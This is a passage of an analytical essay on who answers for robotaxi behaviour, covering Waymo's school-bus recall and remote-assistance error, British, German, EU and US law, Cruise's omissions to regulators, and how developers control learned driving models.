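At first, Waymo installed the correction without declaring a recall. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it had stopped driving at school times, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall for that fix (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall eight days later. The email may not have been the reason, because the company had begun assessing the risk in October.

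Waymo had installed the new software in every car more than three weeks before it filed the recall report on 10 December. The recall therefore changed nothing in the cars, but it put the cause and the dates on the public record. Outsiders can see which committee approved the correction and which approved the recall, while no comparable public record exists for Uber's decisions before the Tempe crash. The recall report doesn't show who decided to keep the cars running at school times.

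### Should the cars have stopped at school times?

On 20 November, the Austin district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until the company had completed more thorough updates and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) that Waymo "respectfully declined" because it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk.

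Waymo believed it had already solved the problem. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). He added that Waymo's cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The company also pointed out that nobody had been hurt, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

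The pause would also have had drawbacks. It would have taken the cars off the road for more than eight hours each school day, including both rush hours, even where there was no school bus. Some passengers would have switched to human drivers, who crash more often if Waymo's figures are right. The district's condition was also impossible to meet, because no developer can guarantee that its cars will never break a traffic law.

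But the absence of injuries is weaker evidence than it sounds. By mid-January 2026 the two school systems had recorded about 30 illegal passes. If one pass in every fifty hit a child, the chance of getting through 30 without a collision would be

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

Waymo could therefore have had a clean record even at a level of risk that no parent would accept. The actual risk was probably much lower, because the cars' sensors were still working and would often have detected a child in time, as Waymo noted in the recall report. But the sensors can't detect a child through a bus, and the child a Waymo car hit in Santa Monica that January had come out from between stopped vehicles.

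The claim about human drivers is harder to check. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but the company gave no figures in the recall report. Waymo also had little time to observe the updated cars. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported the claim on 5 December, 18 days after the rollout ended, with Thanksgiving in between. Waymo's confidence must have come largely from tests and simulations.

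The claim may still have been true. Peña said in January that Waymo's cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week, according to Education Week (2026). If that meant 2,000 encounters, two violations a week would be one in every thousand. We would need to know what Waymo counts as an encounter, and how many violations cameras missed, before comparing this rate with that of human drivers.

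Even if Waymo's cars compared favourably with human drivers, that wouldn't settle whether Waymo should have paused. Police can't correct the habits of every driver in Austin at once, but Waymo can change all its cars and withdraw them while it does so. Once a company has found a dangerous fault in its own fleet, being somewhat better than human drivers is a low standard for leaving the cars on the road.

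Waymo's refusal was reasonable on 20 November, when it had just finished the update and had no clear evidence that updated cars were still passing buses. Evidence came on 1 December, when a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, Sneed said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. By mid-January the Austin total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and the district again asked for a pause.

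By then Waymo should have agreed to some restriction, even if it didn't accept the district's exact terms. It could have kept its cars off streets with bus stops when school buses were running, or put an operator in each car until several school weeks had passed without a violation. Waymo restricted its service after the San Antonio flood while it worked on the software, so it was able to limit service when it agreed about the danger.

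### A wrong answer from Michigan

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes what happened next.

The car sent Waymo's remote assistance staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo car did, and nobody crashed.

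Waymo's recall report had described a different fault. Here the car stopped correctly and waited until a person gave it the wrong information. Changing the order of priorities couldn't prevent that, because once the car treated the answer as true, nothing required it to keep waiting. The case illustrates Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's point that keeping a person in the loop doesn't guarantee control. Waymo had let the worker answer a question on which children's safety depended, and the car acted on a single mistaken reply.

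Whether it is fair to blame the worker, as prosecutors blamed Vasquez in Tempe, depends on what the worker could see, how long the worker had to answer, and whether Waymo had explained that "No" would send the car past the bus. The NTSB's preliminary findings don't cover these points. But people at Waymo designed the question and decided how much weight the answer would have. They could have required a second opinion, or made the car wait whenever its own sensors suggested that the signals might be on, since an unnecessary wait behind a bus lasts only a minute or so.

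Waymo also had notice that remote assistance might matter. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, had asked about the role of remote staff and the criteria they used to decide whether a car could proceed past a stopped school bus. Remote staff gave the wrong answer less than six weeks later.

The NTSB is also examining a case from 14 January, in which a Waymo car passed another Austin bus. It took up a violation from 25 March too, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026).

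### Most incidents came after the update

In November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a *recall query* into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

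This is serious for Waymo, but the update may still have had an effect. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, whereas the period afterwards included about 35 weeks of school. If there had been 20 incidents before that date and 30 after it, the rate would have fallen from 2.2 a week to 0.9, even though most of the incidents came after the update.

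The Austin figures suggest a smaller improvement at first. The total rose by five between late November and mid-January, about one per school week, compared with 1.5 a week before. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

NHTSA may also be counting cases that the update was not meant to prevent. Waymo's recall concerned cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. The agency's information request covered any case in which a car passed a bus while its stop arm was out, whatever the cause, including wrong answers from remote staff.

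Developers can change a fleet's software without gaining control over how the cars behave. Waymo could update every car within twelve days, but that winter it couldn't make them reliably wait for school buses, which was the purpose of the updates. Fast updates helped the company try again, but children in Austin were exposed to the risk between attempts.

Waymo says it has since made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, The Straits Times reported. The company linked 12 citations to the original fault in the seven weeks to 14 November 2025. At that rate, it would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026. Luck can't plausibly explain a difference that large, so if Waymo's statement is accurate and the authorities are still issuing tickets as before, the cars have probably improved a great deal.

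Citations don't capture every violation, though. A car can pass a bus that has no working camera, or pass one in a place where nobody sends Waymo a ticket. The first case in Waymo's recall report didn't lead to a citation.

NHTSA is in a better position to judge. It asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, so it may be able to calculate how often the cars failed to wait before and after each software change. It could also separate the later cases by cause. If cars kept moving off to avoid delaying buses, the November update didn't correct the fault it was designed to fix. If the cars failed to recognise the signals, or remote staff gave wrong answers, the update may have worked while other faults remained. The agency can ask for a new or wider recall if it finds the remedy inadequate.

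The NTSB will try to establish the probable cause of the 12 January incident and recommend ways to prevent others. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or early 2028.

The dates of the later incidents will matter most for judging Waymo's decision to keep driving at school times. If nearly all of them happened before April, the company eventually corrected its fleet, but a pause that winter would have prevented many of them in Austin. If they continued through the autumn without producing citations, Waymo has been relying on citation counts that miss the behaviour it is trying to stop.

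## How does the law hold developers to these choices?

Police can fine a person for a traffic violation such as driving past a stopped school bus. When officers in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they couldn't write a ticket because the car had no driver. People at Waymo had decided how the car should handle turns, but the officers had no way to hold them responsible for that decision.

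Lawmakers can solve this by naming someone who must answer for choices made before the drive, but they have named different people and companies. Some countries also require a developer to persuade an official that its cars are safe before they carry passengers, while others let it launch first and have the regulator step in if it finds a defect.

### One company for every car

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every authorised vehicle to have an *authorised self-driving entity*, which has general responsibility for ensuring that the car keeps driving safely and legally. A public register will list this entity. If Lucid builds a robotaxi, Nuro supplies its driving system and Uber runs the app, a pedestrian could look up which company has that responsibility.

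The transport secretary authorises a vehicle only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody watching the road. The authorisation also lists where and in what circumstances the vehicle can do this, so the operational design domain (ODD) becomes a legal limit as well as an engineering one.

When nobody in the car is ready to drive, a licensed operator must also deal with problems during the journey. The developer may hold this licence itself. The self-driving entity escapes sanction if the operator's failure to meet its legal duties was the whole cause of a traffic violation. In the Austin case, a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus wasn't loading. A British regulator would have to decide whether that mistake was the whole cause of the violation. It probably wasn't, because the car was designed to act on a single answer.

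The Act also avoids the question of whether a computer can have a guilty mind. A car commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence for a human driver, assuming nothing can be proved about that driver's mental state. The government can then order the company to change the car's behaviour, make it compensate people, fine it, or suspend the authorisation.

Some authorised cars will have a person in the driving seat who may need to take over, roughly as at Level 3. Under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this person is the *user-in-charge* and commits no offence because of how the car drives itself. If the car speeds past a school while they are reading, the company has to answer for it. The user-in-charge is still responsible for matters such as insurance.

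Her immunity ends if the car signals her to take over and she hasn't done so by the deadline. Even then, the car must deal safely with her failure to respond, and she keeps her immunity for any offence that results if it doesn't. This is a good safeguard against making her a moral crumple zone for the company. But she has to prove that the system was driving at the time, and the evidence will usually be in the company's records. Insurers have the same difficulty, and access to this data is still unsettled, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

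### How careful is "careful and competent"?

The Act requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June 2026 the government published a draft in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft set the standard at "equivalent to" such drivers, although the Act allows a higher one.

Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard was too low for machines that never get tired or drunk. The government replied that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that demanding more than the emerging international rules require would delay cars that could save lives. The second reason is better, because the first also applies to the chosen standard. According to the paper, the responses produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving.

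Officials also considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. They rejected it because British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some time, and because collision figures can be collected only after the cars are on the road. The draft instead lists ten principles for how the cars should behave. For example, they should anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and interact safely with vulnerable road users.

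Examiners can test behaviour before launch, which is better than waiting for crash statistics. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach with a more specific benchmark, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. But a principle about anticipating hazards doesn't determine whether a car should pass a school at 15 mph or 17. The developer has to choose a speed, and an official has to judge whether a careful driver would have chosen it.

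The sixth principle, that cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", is harder to apply. The draft doesn't define "disproportionate" or specify whether to compare the new risk with the company's old setting or with human driving. Suppose a company moves its cars further from cyclists, which reduces total injuries but raises serious injuries among passengers from two a year to five. The risk to passengers is higher than under the old setting, but if human drivers would have seriously injured eight a year, it is still lower than with human driving.

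In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the technology trade association techUK supports the standard but wants more guidance on applying it. That seems right, and regulators may need the guidance as much as the companies do.

### Hiding a safety problem

In Britain, developers face the heaviest penalties for the offences of giving the government false or misleading information that bears on safety and failing to provide safety information that the law requires. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, but the company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions.

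Individuals can also be guilty. Regulations can require a company to nominate someone, with her consent, to be responsible for the information it provides. If the company commits the offence, she is guilty too unless she proves that she did everything reasonable to prevent it. A senior manager who agreed to the offence or knowingly ignored it is also guilty. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, rising to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

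Suppose engineers find that a car's cameras work poorly in low sun, the company leaves those results out of its application, and the car hits a pedestrian at sunset. Prosecutors would have to show what the missing results would have revealed. They wouldn't have to identify the programmer whose work caused the injury, a requirement that is one of the main obstacles to convicting anyone for a design choice.

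The nominated person nearly meets the tracing condition, since she has agreed to be responsible and the threat of prison gives her a strong reason to read the test reports. But she is responsible for the accuracy of what the company disclosed, not for the choice itself. If the company reports the camera problem honestly and the government authorises the car anyway, nobody has committed this offence. That is defensible because a public official has then shared in the decision.

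Investigators can also require a company to produce a particular current or former employee for questioning. Prosecutors generally can't use that person's answers against them, including an admission of a poor engineering decision, except in cases about false or withheld information. The public might not hear the answers, because anyone who receives such information commits an offence by passing it on without legal authority.

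Very little of this was in force by late 2026. The government can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until Parliament approves the safety principles, and techUK reported in October that officials still had to analyse the consultation responses. Another consultation, on the wider rules, should follow around the turn of the year. The government now aims to have the full system running in late 2027.

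Britain has brought in two parts of its law ahead of the rest. Since May 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to run pilot taxi services, with the consent of local transport authorities, according to Business Motoring's *Government opens applications for self-driving taxi operations* (2026). In July, ministers put regulations before Parliament to reserve words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for authorised vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of two years in prison for breaking the rules. A company that sold driver assistance in Britain under a name like Full Self-Driving could break these rules.

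### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany legislated for driverless vehicles in 2021, three years before Britain. Its law requires a *technical supervisor*, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle all the time. If the vehicle meets something it can't handle, it must stop somewhere safe on its own and contact the supervisor.

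When a crash blocks the road and the car proposes driving around it, a person looks at the scene and decides whether it should. This answers part of the objection that nobody at the developer saw the particular street. But that person cannot intervene when a child steps out from behind a van, and had no say in how fast the car was going.

Responsibility for those choices is spread over several other parties, each with a fairly clear task. The manufacturer must assess the risks and show the federal vehicle authority that the car meets the technical requirements. A state authority approves the area where the car will run. The vehicle's *keeper*, usually the company operating it, must maintain it and make sure that someone does the supervisor's job. After a crash, however, people may look first at the supervisor, because she is the only individual whose decision appears in the record of the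 journey.

German lawmakers also settled one safety parameter themselves, rather than leaving it to developers. If a car can't avoid harming someone, it must give human life the highest priority and may not weigh people by personal characteristics such as age or sex. This is one of the clearest cases of a car following the public's distant reasons. The law doesn't specify how much risk a car may impose in ordinary driving, although that risk affects many more people.

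### Approval in one country, sale in many

In most of Europe, a manufacturer can't sell a new type of car until a public authority has tested and approved it, a process called *type approval*. The European Union extended this process to fully automated vehicles in 2022, at first for no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year.

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that sets international vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (ADS) (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers will need an audited system for managing safety, and must monitor their cars after launch and store safety data. The proposal also required simulation, track and road tests, along with a safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Developers make these choices anyway, but an outsider will now check how they made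 them.

The forum voted twice on identical rules. In one vote, parties to a 1958 agreement, including Britain, Japan and the EU, agreed that a car approved in one of their countries can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada voted separately under a 1998 agreement that does not provide for countries to recognize each other's approvals, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. An official told the paper's news agency that he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

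Neither vote binds every country. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), a country in the first group can tell the UN that it disagrees with the regulation or won't apply it from the start. Countries in the second group have to put the rules through their own lawmaking procedures and may decide not to adopt them, so the American vote didn't change what an American developer has to do.

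Type approval makes the manufacturer justify its choices before launch to an authority that can refuse approval. Its weakness comes from mutual recognition, under which countries accept each other's approvals. If officials in one country approve a car too readily, people in another may be hurt, and they can't vote out the government that employs those officials. They can still demand that their own government restrict where the car drives.

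Software updates also complicate regulation, because they can change how a car behaves after an authority has approved it. UN rules already require manufacturers to have an approved process for managing updates and to go back to the authority when an update affects what it approved. But it can be hard to judge whether an update has that effect. For example, Waymo changed how its software predicted other road users' intentions, and this unexpectedly caused its cars to drive past school buses.

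### The United States checks afterwards

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A company attaches a label declaring that the car meets the federal safety standards, and it can start selling without approval from NHTSA. The agency can test cars later, investigate defects and order recalls.

This works fairly well for brakes and airbags because the standards specify how those parts must perform. But no federal standard covers how well software drives, so a robotaxi can comply with every standard and still be bad at detecting pedestrians. NHTSA has to treat such a fault as a defect, usually after it has appeared on the road.

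On 3 September 2026, Tesla began offering rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a car that it had certified itself and that has no steering wheel, mirrors or brake pedal. The next day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla had complied with federal rules that typically require these parts, according to an Associated Press report in NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026).

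Amazon's Zoox, which also runs a taxi without a steering wheel, went through the same dispute earlier. It certified the vehicle in 2022, and NHTSA began questioning the certification in 2023. The dispute ended in 2025, when the agency exempted the vehicles for demonstration purposes and Zoox agreed to remove its statements that the vehicles met all the standards. In July 2026 NHTSA granted Zoox a further exemption.

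An exemption makes it easier to see who decided what, because Zoox had to apply for it, and the agency had to give reasons and can attach conditions. When Tesla certifies the Cybercab, Tesla alone has judged that the car complies, and it bears the consequences if it is wrong. That may help anyone trying to trace the decision, since no official shares the blame, but it also means that pedestrians in Austin share the road with a car whose compliance nobody independent checked beforehand.

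Both disputes mainly concern equipment. Even if NHTSA finds that the Cybercab meets every standard, it won't have decided whether Tesla set a reasonable speed for passing a school.

States fill some of this gap by deciding who may run a driverless service. California requires permits from two agencies and can withdraw them, as it did when Waymo lost access to the freeways. Texas began requiring state authorisation in 2026 but, like the federal government, largely relies on the company's own statement that its vehicles can obey traffic law and meet the other conditions.

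California has also addressed the problem officers faced in San Bruno. Since July 2026, police there have been able to send a *notice of noncompliance* to the manufacturer of a driverless car that breaks a traffic law. The statute sets no fine for the violation itself, so the notice serves mainly as evidence for the agency that controls the permit. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, proposed requiring developers to prepare a safety case. That would bring American law closer to the UN rules, though preparing a safety case is less demanding than getting an official to accept it.

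### What Cruise told regulators

A regulator can check afterwards only if it finds out what happened. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked hard but ran her over and stopped with her underneath.

The car then started moving again. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after certain collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, a case in which pulling over made sense. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

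The first impact would have been difficult for anyone to avoid. The car moved again because its software misclassified the collision and applied a rule that people had chosen beforehand. A human driver would have known she had hit somebody and would probably have got out to look. Cruise later recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep them still in similar cases.

Cruise met with several agencies the next day. According to a law firm that the company hired to investigate, staff meant to rely on the full video to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some of the meetings. They didn't mention the dragging aloud, although more than a hundred employees knew about it by then. The firm blamed bad judgement and hostility towards regulators, and found no proof that staff had set out to deceive them. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports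 to NHTSA.

| Authority | Objection | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | The cars were unsafe, and Cruise had misrepresented their safety | Suspended its driverless permits, October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Cruise withheld information about the crash | $112,500, June 2024 |
| NHTSA | Crash reports left out the dragging | $1.5 million and closer reporting, September 2024 |
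| US Department of Justice | Cruise filed a false report to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 criminal fine, November 2024 |

Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that was losing billions. Losing its permits hurt much more. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other senior people. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

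Three of the four penalties against Cruise were only for what it had failed to tell officials, and the fourth was partly for that, so nobody had to prove that the rule about pulling over was negligent. Penalizing omissions is a practical way to hold a developer to its choices, because an omission from a report is much easier to prove than a careless decision about software. Full reporting also matters for safety, because until the agencies knew about the dragging, they had no reason to ask whether the other cars would do the same.

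The failed video would have been a weaker excuse under the British Act. If the law had required Cruise to provide the information, failing to do so would have been an offence even without any plan to deceive, unless the company had taken all reasonable precautions. Telling the officials in a sentence what the video showed was surely a reasonable precaution. The 14-year maximum wouldn't have applied to this crash, because Cruise's failure to provide the information came after it, but it would have applied if another Cruise car had then dragged somebody in the same way.

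### Do present rules secure meaningful human control?

Delft researchers Simeon Calvert and Arkady Zgonnikov think automated vehicles lack meaningful human control. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025) describes their workshop with 11 invited experts from universities, research institutes, industry and government. After a talk on meaningful human control, the participants discussed in small groups where it is missing and what their organisations could do about it.

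Many of the participants' worries were about drivers of partly automated cars. They said these drivers trust the software too much, sometimes don't know which mode it is in, and passed a driving test that didn't cover it. Participants also thought the cars lacked adequate backups for when a system or its driver fails, and that competition was pushing companies to launch too soon. They said regulators interpret vague rules in different ways.

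Their most important point for developers is that naming someone as liable doesn't necessarily put responsibility where it belongs. A law that made the driver liable for everything a car does would be clear but unfair. The same objection applies to holding a nominated manager liable if she signs whatever the engineers give her.

The participants proposed three remedies:

- Governments, manufacturers and researchers should form learning communities around particular uses, such as trucking or public transport.
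- Drivers should face continuing assessment, perhaps in simulators, as pilots do.
- Authorities should certify the cars continually, including software updates that change how they drive.

Calvert and Zgonnikov add that authorities can no longer sensibly certify drivers and vehicles separately, because safety depends on how the two work together.

A workshop with eleven participants can identify problems but can't show how common they are. The paper reports general agreement without ranking the issues, and it notes that the findings aren't necessarily its authors' own views. It also says the driver must supervise a Level 3 system, whereas the industry standard lets the driver stop watching until the car signals them to take over. This difference matters because Britain's immunity for the user-in-charge addresses the unfairness that worried the participants. Part of their criticism is therefore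 about American and European practice at the time, and newer laws have begun to address it.

Continuing certification is the most relevant remedy for robotaxis. An examiner who tested Waymo's software beside a loading school bus in August 2025 might have caught the fault before it reached the fleet. But the correction in November would also have needed approval, and the faulty version would have stayed on the road during the review. A workable scheme would probably let companies install urgent restrictions immediately and have them examined later, but require prior approval for changes that make cars more assertive.

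### Paying victims without finding fault

Some lawyers and economists would put less effort into finding the responsible person. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm its cars cause even if it was careful. Insurance can have a similar effect. In Britain, a 2018 law makes the insurer pay when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The law firm CMS, in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, expects the 2018 law to cover civil claims alongside the compensation the government can order.

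Liability without fault helps an injured person because she doesn't have to find out which engineer set a threshold or persuade a court that the choice was careless. In Germany, the keeper of a vehicle has long been liable in this way, and the law doubles the maximum payment when an automated system was driving.

Strict liability can also make developers more cautious. It makes a company pay for every injury, without a court having to decide what a careful programmer would have done. Suppose a slower setting would cost a company £3 million a year and prevent two serious injuries, each worth £2 million in compensation. Under strict liability, the company saves £4 million in compensation by slowing down, so it does. If it pays only when a court finds it negligent, and it expects to win half the cases, it expects to save only £2 million and keeps the faster setting.

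But the result depends on how much compensation the company must pay. If each injury cost it £1 million, the strictly liable company would also keep the faster setting, and two people a year would be injured and compensated. Most of us would want somebody to justify that decision, above all to people who never agreed to share the road with the cars. Insurance can further weaken the incentive to be careful if insurers lack the data to charge a reckless developer more than a careful one.

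Liability for injuries also does not cover dangerous behaviour that injures no one. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses dozens of times without hitting a child, so there was nobody to compensate. Only a regulator or a permit authority could demand a change. The British compensation orders go a little further and cover even "inconvenience or annoyance", which might include being stuck behind stranded robotaxis.

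Supporters of meaningful human control therefore have no reason to oppose strict liability, but it can't replace what they are asking for. A victim may want an explanation as well as money, and other people who cross the same street may want that explanation too. Cruise reportedly paid the woman its car dragged between $8 million and $12 million, several times its total fines. The settlement compensated her, but officials learned how the car had behaved because they insisted on seeing the evidence.

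The EU's new product liability rules combine the two aims to some extent. They apply to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and treat software as a product. A victim has to show that the car was defective, but not that anyone was careless. If she has a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the car was defective. A developer that won't disclose how it set the gap its cars leave beside a cyclist may therefore have to pay compensation even if the victim hasn't proved that the gap was unsafe.

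## Where does developers' control run out?

Developers determine much less of what a car does when its software learns from recordings of human drivers than when they set a speed limit or a braking threshold. For example, the software may have learned from such recordings how much room to leave a cyclist. A court can order the company to disclose how it chose that gap, but perhaps nobody chose it. Developers' control is similarly limited when a car gets into a situation that no engineer thought of, or acts on an answer from a remote worker in another state, though they made choices beforehand in all these cases.

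### Situations nobody foresaw

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, imagines a woman called Jacinta whose self-driving car takes a detour down a tree-lined street. A small child runs out from behind some parked cars. The sensors take a few seconds to detect the child because the trees cast striped shadows across the road. The car then prompts Jacinta to take over, but she doesn't have enough time, and it hits and injures the child.

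Porter thinks the people responsible for the car arguably weren't negligent in failing to foresee this. That seems too lenient, because sunlight through trees is an ordinary driving condition, and a company that hadn't tested for it would look careless. Her point is more convincing for strange combinations, such as a child in a silver costume running past a lorry with a mirrored side on a bright day.

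Developers can't list every such combination, but they can predict that some will occur. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of strange situation, and a car meets each kind once in a billion miles. A test driver will probably never see any particular kind. But Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that the company's fleet drove four million miles a week, and a fleet driving that far would meet about four strange situations every week.

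This is why many philosophers think a developer can be responsible for a harm it didn't foresee. It knew that its cars would meet situations outside its tests, and it released them anyway. But it isn't obvious whether the developer is responsible for the child's injury or only for having taken a risk. Suppose two companies release equally untested software, but only the first company's car hits a child. If each is responsible only for the risk, they are equally to blame. Yet most people would blame the first company more, although it was merely unluckier. Philosophers call this problem *moral luck*.

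Porter answers by separating two kinds of responsibility, a distinction she takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A harm is *attributable* to people when it gives us a basis for judging them morally. They are *blameworthy* if they also did something wrong. In her view, the injury itself is attributable to everyone who took part in the decision to let the machine drive, even though they could neither foresee nor control what it did later. They are blameworthy if they were negligent, if they weighed the likelihood and severity of harm but not moral values, or if the purpose of using the car didn't justify the risk.

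So Porter's account covers the particular harm, but only by making an exception to the usual rule that responsibility requires knowledge and control. The exception is plausible if being responsible mainly means having to answer to the victim. A surgeon whose patient dies of an unpredictable reaction owes the family an explanation, even if she was right to operate. Punishing her would be much harder to justify. Bo's legal test is whether a programmer could have foreseen the risk, so it would probably excuse a car developer in the same position.

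Developers can also prepare for unforeseen situations by programming a car to slow down when its software has low confidence in what it has detected. This doesn't help if the software misreads a hazard with high confidence. The Waymo car that drove into floodwater in San Antonio was going about 40 mph, so any such safeguard it had evidently didn't slow it enough.

### When nobody wrote the rule

A *learned driving model* is software whose driving behaviour comes mainly from training on data. In *end-to-end* training, engineers train the whole process at once, from sensor data to a path or steering and braking commands. Tesla switched its Full Self-Driving system to this design for city streets with version 12, and wrote in the release notes that a single neural network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. The British company Wayve has built its business on the same approach.

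Training usually starts with imitation. Engineers show the model a huge number of short recordings of people driving. After each one, a training program compares the path that the model would have taken with the path that the person took, and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network to reduce the difference. In its simplest form, training looks for the numbers that minimise

average of (model's path − human's path)²

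Imitation alone isn't enough because careful drivers rarely crash, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get out of trouble. Developers can add *reinforcement learning*, in which the model drives in simulation, gaining points for progress and losing them for collisions, near misses or broken traffic rules. Training then reinforces whatever driving earns more points.

These points resemble the weights in a conventional planner, but they act only during training. If engineers double a planner's weight on risk to cyclists, the new number is in the car and affects its next decision. If they double the penalty for passing a cyclist too closely, they change how the network is trained, but the penalty itself is not in the car afterwards. The trained network consists of perhaps billions of numbers, none of which is the gap the car leaves beside a cyclist, so engineers have to measure that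 gap.

| What developers adjust | What they can set exactly | What they can only influence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which recordings the model learns from | What it picks up from them |
| Reward terms | How many points a near miss costs | How much room the car then leaves |
| Safety filter | The limits that every path must meet | How often the model proposes a path outside them |
| Tests after training | Which scenes the model must pass | How it behaves in other scenes |
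| ODD | Where and when the car may drive | What it meets there |

Choosing the data is probably the least predictable of these means, because recordings contain habits that nobody meant to teach. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) points out that if most people speed on a stretch of road, cars that learn from them will speed there too. Engineers can remove the recordings of speeding drivers, but only if they have noticed the habit. They may also lose something useful, for example if the drivers who speed there are also the best at merging.

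Developers can regain some direct control with a *safety filter*, a separate program that checks each path the model proposes. If a path breaks a fixed limit, such as Mobileye's minimum following distance, the filter replaces it, usually with braking. Waymo, whose software now relies on a large trained model, said in December 2025 that its cars check the model's paths on board before following them. A filter can enforce a minimum gap regardless of what the model has learned. But a filter that relies on the same model's description of the street may share that model's mistakes, and a path through a pedestrian that both miss will pass the check.

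Tests after training matter more for these models because retraining can change all of the car's behaviour at once. An engineer who edits one rule about school zones can be fairly confident that she hasn't changed how the car merges, but if she retrains the model with more school zones, she has to test merging again. Tests can also only sample a behaviour. Suppose the new version handles 1,000 varied scenes with a stopped school bus without an error. It could still have a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, since a model with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting them all right. A fleet that met 2,000 stopped school buses a week would then illegally drive past about six of them.

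Some developers also train models to generate explanations of their driving. In 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia published a driving model called Alpamayo-R1, which generates a short explanation along with the path it plans to take, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is about to cross. This is useful to engineers who have to sort through thousands of odd manoeuvres. But the model generates the explanation just as it generates the path, and the explanation could be plausible even if the manoeuvre had another cause. Nvidia used reinforcement learning to make the explanations agree with the manoeuvres, which suggests that they wouldn't reliably agree otherwise. Even an explanation that agrees with the manoeuvre could be wrong about its cause. If a car slows down at every crossing, for example, the explanation could mention a pedestrian whose presence made no difference.

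Engineers can check an explanation that a car slowed for a pedestrian by rerunning the scene in simulation without the pedestrian. If the car slows down anyway, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. The tracking condition requires the same test, and engineers can apply it to a model that produces no explanations. Explanations are therefore useful mainly for choosing which fact to change.

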